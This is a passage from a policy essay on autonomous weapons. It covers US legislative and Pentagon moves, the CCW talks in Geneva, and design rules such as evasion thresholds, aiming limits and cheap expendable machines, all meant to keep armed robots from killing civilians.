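A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego sent Hegseth a letter, which his office published, objecting to the short deadline and to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He feared that weaker reviews would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked which staff would work on preventing harm to civilians. He also warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents, as in the imagined case of the radar on the school roof.

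Gallego expects adversaries to do this because the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an incident. That gives an army a selfish reason for restraint even in a war between states, where civilians' goodwill otherwise counts for less. If the checkpoint were outside an American base in an allied country, rather than in enemy territory, C, the cost of killing a civilian, would include the risk of losing the base.

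Congress may put some of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into statute, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. The draft would also require weapons to have a way for operators to intervene and a fail-safe that restores manual control.

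The draft would also require the military to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and to keep a central record of failures and near misses. For the checkpoint robot, such records could show how often it had almost shot a harmless driver, the best early warning that its threshold is too low. The records would help American auditors and perhaps Congress, but a foreign government would be unlikely to see them.

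The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft, which is not yet law, would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against opponents who adapt, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Hegseth wants a single headquarters for crewless weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he announced the command on 30 September and that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, though officials say Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective" crewless forces quickly while "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission statement does not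 mention civilians. Even so, a command has less reason to let its machines kill to protect themselves if they are cheap.

### Restraint by choice of the user or supplier

Some armed forces already use weapons more cautiously than the hardware requires. Just Security gives the example of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone. These could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but operators still flew them until the final dive. Anduril's Altius is a similar case.

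Such caution is easy to introduce and to abandon. If delays or jamming give a commander a reason to drop the approval step, he only has to change settings and orders, because the drone can already operate without it.

A supplier might instead try to preserve restraint by refusing some military work. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. A company that refuses such work can withhold its software and make the issue public, but it cannot stop an army from buying from a competitor. Its refusal therefore has a lasting effect only if its product is much better or if other companies refuse too.

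### The talks in Geneva

An international rule would bind competitors as well, at least in principle. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty restricting particularly harmful weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026 their expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, including the definition quoted earlier. According to the group chair's summary the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements require human judgement and control over these weapons, measures to reduce risk, and clear responsibility for their use.

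Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had insisted on deleting important paragraphs at the last minute. Under an earlier draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), states were not to make or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from the few needed for training and developing countermeasures. Even this rule would probably not have changed the checkpoint robot's threshold. A robot that fires at 69 percent certainty could be used lawfully on a battlefield with no civilians, for example, so its owner could keep it.

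Russia's delegate told the same meeting that existing law was enough and that each state should decide for itself how humans control its weapons. He added that autonomous weapons could have large advantages under the law of war. Arkin made a similar case for robots, but he supported a moratorium, while Russia opposes new restrictions.

The treaty's review conference took up the matter in November. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, the 128 member countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and have experts report back in 2028, but their decision does not mention a legally binding one. Members decide by consensus, which let Russia block formal negotiations all week, so the others had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. Diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey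 also resisted binding rules.

The Red Cross had wanted binding rules within a year. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm decide who dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology". On that view, letting the robot decide would be unacceptable even if its threshold were raised from 0.69 to 0.98. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said that some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, are easy to buy or build, so criminals and armed groups could have them too. A treaty between states would do little to restrain those groups.

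### What an opponent can check

A rule about firing thresholds would be very hard to enforce. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, because it did not need a data link to an operator. According to Just Security, the manufacturer disputed this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out such strikes. If outsiders cannot agree on whether a person chose the target, they are unlikely to be able to tell whether the software required 98 percent certainty or 69 percent. Even if inspectors read the code, its owner could load a different version after they left.

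A rule would be easier to enforce if breaches were visible from outside. Designers could also build machines so that their owners gain little by cheating. In the two-player game, an army facing an equal opponent dropped restraint because it gained one point by doing so and lost only half a point for harming civilians. If a better design cut that gain below half a point, the army would do best to stay restrained whatever its opponent did, even without inspections.

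### Letting a swarm take the first blow

Leys proposes that swarms should often hold fire until they are attacked. One advantage is that radar tracks and video can show who fired first, though governments may still argue about an incident far out at sea. A swarm that waits for a real attack would also not fire on the radar on the school.

The rule's risk to the mission depends on how many drones the swarm can spare. Suppose a swarm of 20 needs 12 to complete its mission, and the first attack has a 20 percent chance of destroying each drone. If the losses are independent, at least 12 drones survive 99 percent of the time. If the chance is 50 percent, at least 12 survive only 25 percent of the time, and the commander has a strong reason to break the rule. But losses may not be independent, since one jammer or explosion could disable the whole swarm.

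Opponents could also attack and withdraw before the swarm responds. If each attack destroyed an average of 20 percent of the remaining drones, only six or seven of the 20 would be left after five attacks. The rule would therefore have to let the swarm act sooner against an opponent that had already attacked it. By then the two sides may be at war, and the rule would be most useful before that, in a crisis when neither side is sure that the other means to fight.

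A swarm that is protecting people cannot follow the rule at all if the first blow would fall on them.

### Moving before shooting

The checkpoint robot is a single machine, so it cannot take a hit and keep working. It could try to move out of the way first and shoot only if that failed. Ukrainian and Russian designers have added evasion to their drones without a treaty requiring it, because evasion saves the machine. An army would therefore have little reason to cheat on the part of a rule that required evasion.

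Evasion can begin on very weak evidence, because a mistake costs so little. Let E be the cost of leaving the post unnecessarily. If retreating always saves the robot, it should retreat whenever the probability that the car is hostile exceeds

E / (E + qL)

For the valuable robot that attackers usually destroy, qL was 0.45 and the firing threshold was 0.69. If E is 0.01, the robot should retreat as soon as the probability reaches about 2 percent.

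Retreating can also help distinguish bombers from drivers who cannot stop, which a warning shot cannot do. A driver whose brakes have failed will keep coming after every warning, just as a bomber does, but he is unlikely to turn and follow the robot behind a barrier. In the earlier example, ten bombers and about 50 innocent drivers kept coming after the first warning. If nine of the bombers and only one of the innocent drivers then follow the robot, the share of hostile cars rises from about one in six to nine in ten.

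The drawback is that anyone can make the robot retreat by looking suspicious. If it backs away at a 2 percent suspicion, a few boys on motorcycles could keep it behind the barrier all afternoon while lorries full of weapons drove past. If leaving the road unguarded raises E to 0.1, the threshold for retreating rises to 18 percent, which makes the robot harder to drive away but also leaves it easier to destroy. A bomber whose target is the town rather than the robot would drive on.

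Outsiders cannot tell from watching a robot retreat what it will do when it can retreat no further, and opponents would probably find out by cornering one.

### Shooting only at equipment

A stricter rule would let machines defend themselves only against equipment. This would be consistent with the ICRC (2026) proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people. But equipment such as a car can have people inside, so the rule would protect them only if it limited fire to uncrewed targets, such as missiles and drones.

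Software that excludes people from a target list is as hard to inspect as a threshold, but a physical limit is easier. If the robot's gun mount could not aim lower than, say, 20 degrees above the horizontal, the gun could shoot at drones overhead but not at a car on a level road. An inspector could check this limit in a minute, and changing it would require a workshop. An opponent might even be able to see it in a photograph.

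This limit would leave the robot with no gun to use against anything on the ground. Opponents would notice, and would send a lorry or men on foot instead of a drone. The owner would have to rely on evasion, alarms and a lock on the weapon, and accept that some robots would be stolen. The limit would also not prevent every death in the air. Patriot, for example, killed the crew of the British Tornado after classifying their aircraft as a missile.

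### Buying machines that are cheap enough to lose

An army that accepts the loss of its machines does not need them to shoot in self-defence. Even against skilled attackers, the cheap robot's firing threshold stayed at 0.96. Outsiders can estimate a machine's price from contracts and wreckage, but they cannot so easily tell what secrets it carries or how many replacements its unit has. They hardly need to check a cheap robot's threshold, because its owner would gain too little from lowering it to protect the robot to have a reason to hide the change.

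To keep L low, designers would have to leave secrets out of the machine or make it erase them when someone opens the casing, and commanders would have to avoid making people depend on it for protection.

Cheap machines may also have poorer sensors. In the earlier example, lowering the detector's accuracy from 99 percent to 95 cut the chance that a flagged person was armed from 50 percent to 16. A robot with a threshold of 0.96 would hold its fire in both cases, so the poorer sensor would not put innocent people in more danger, but it would leave the robot further from the certainty it needed to fire on a real attacker. A commander who saw attackers getting through might then lower the threshold, even though he did not mind losing the robot.
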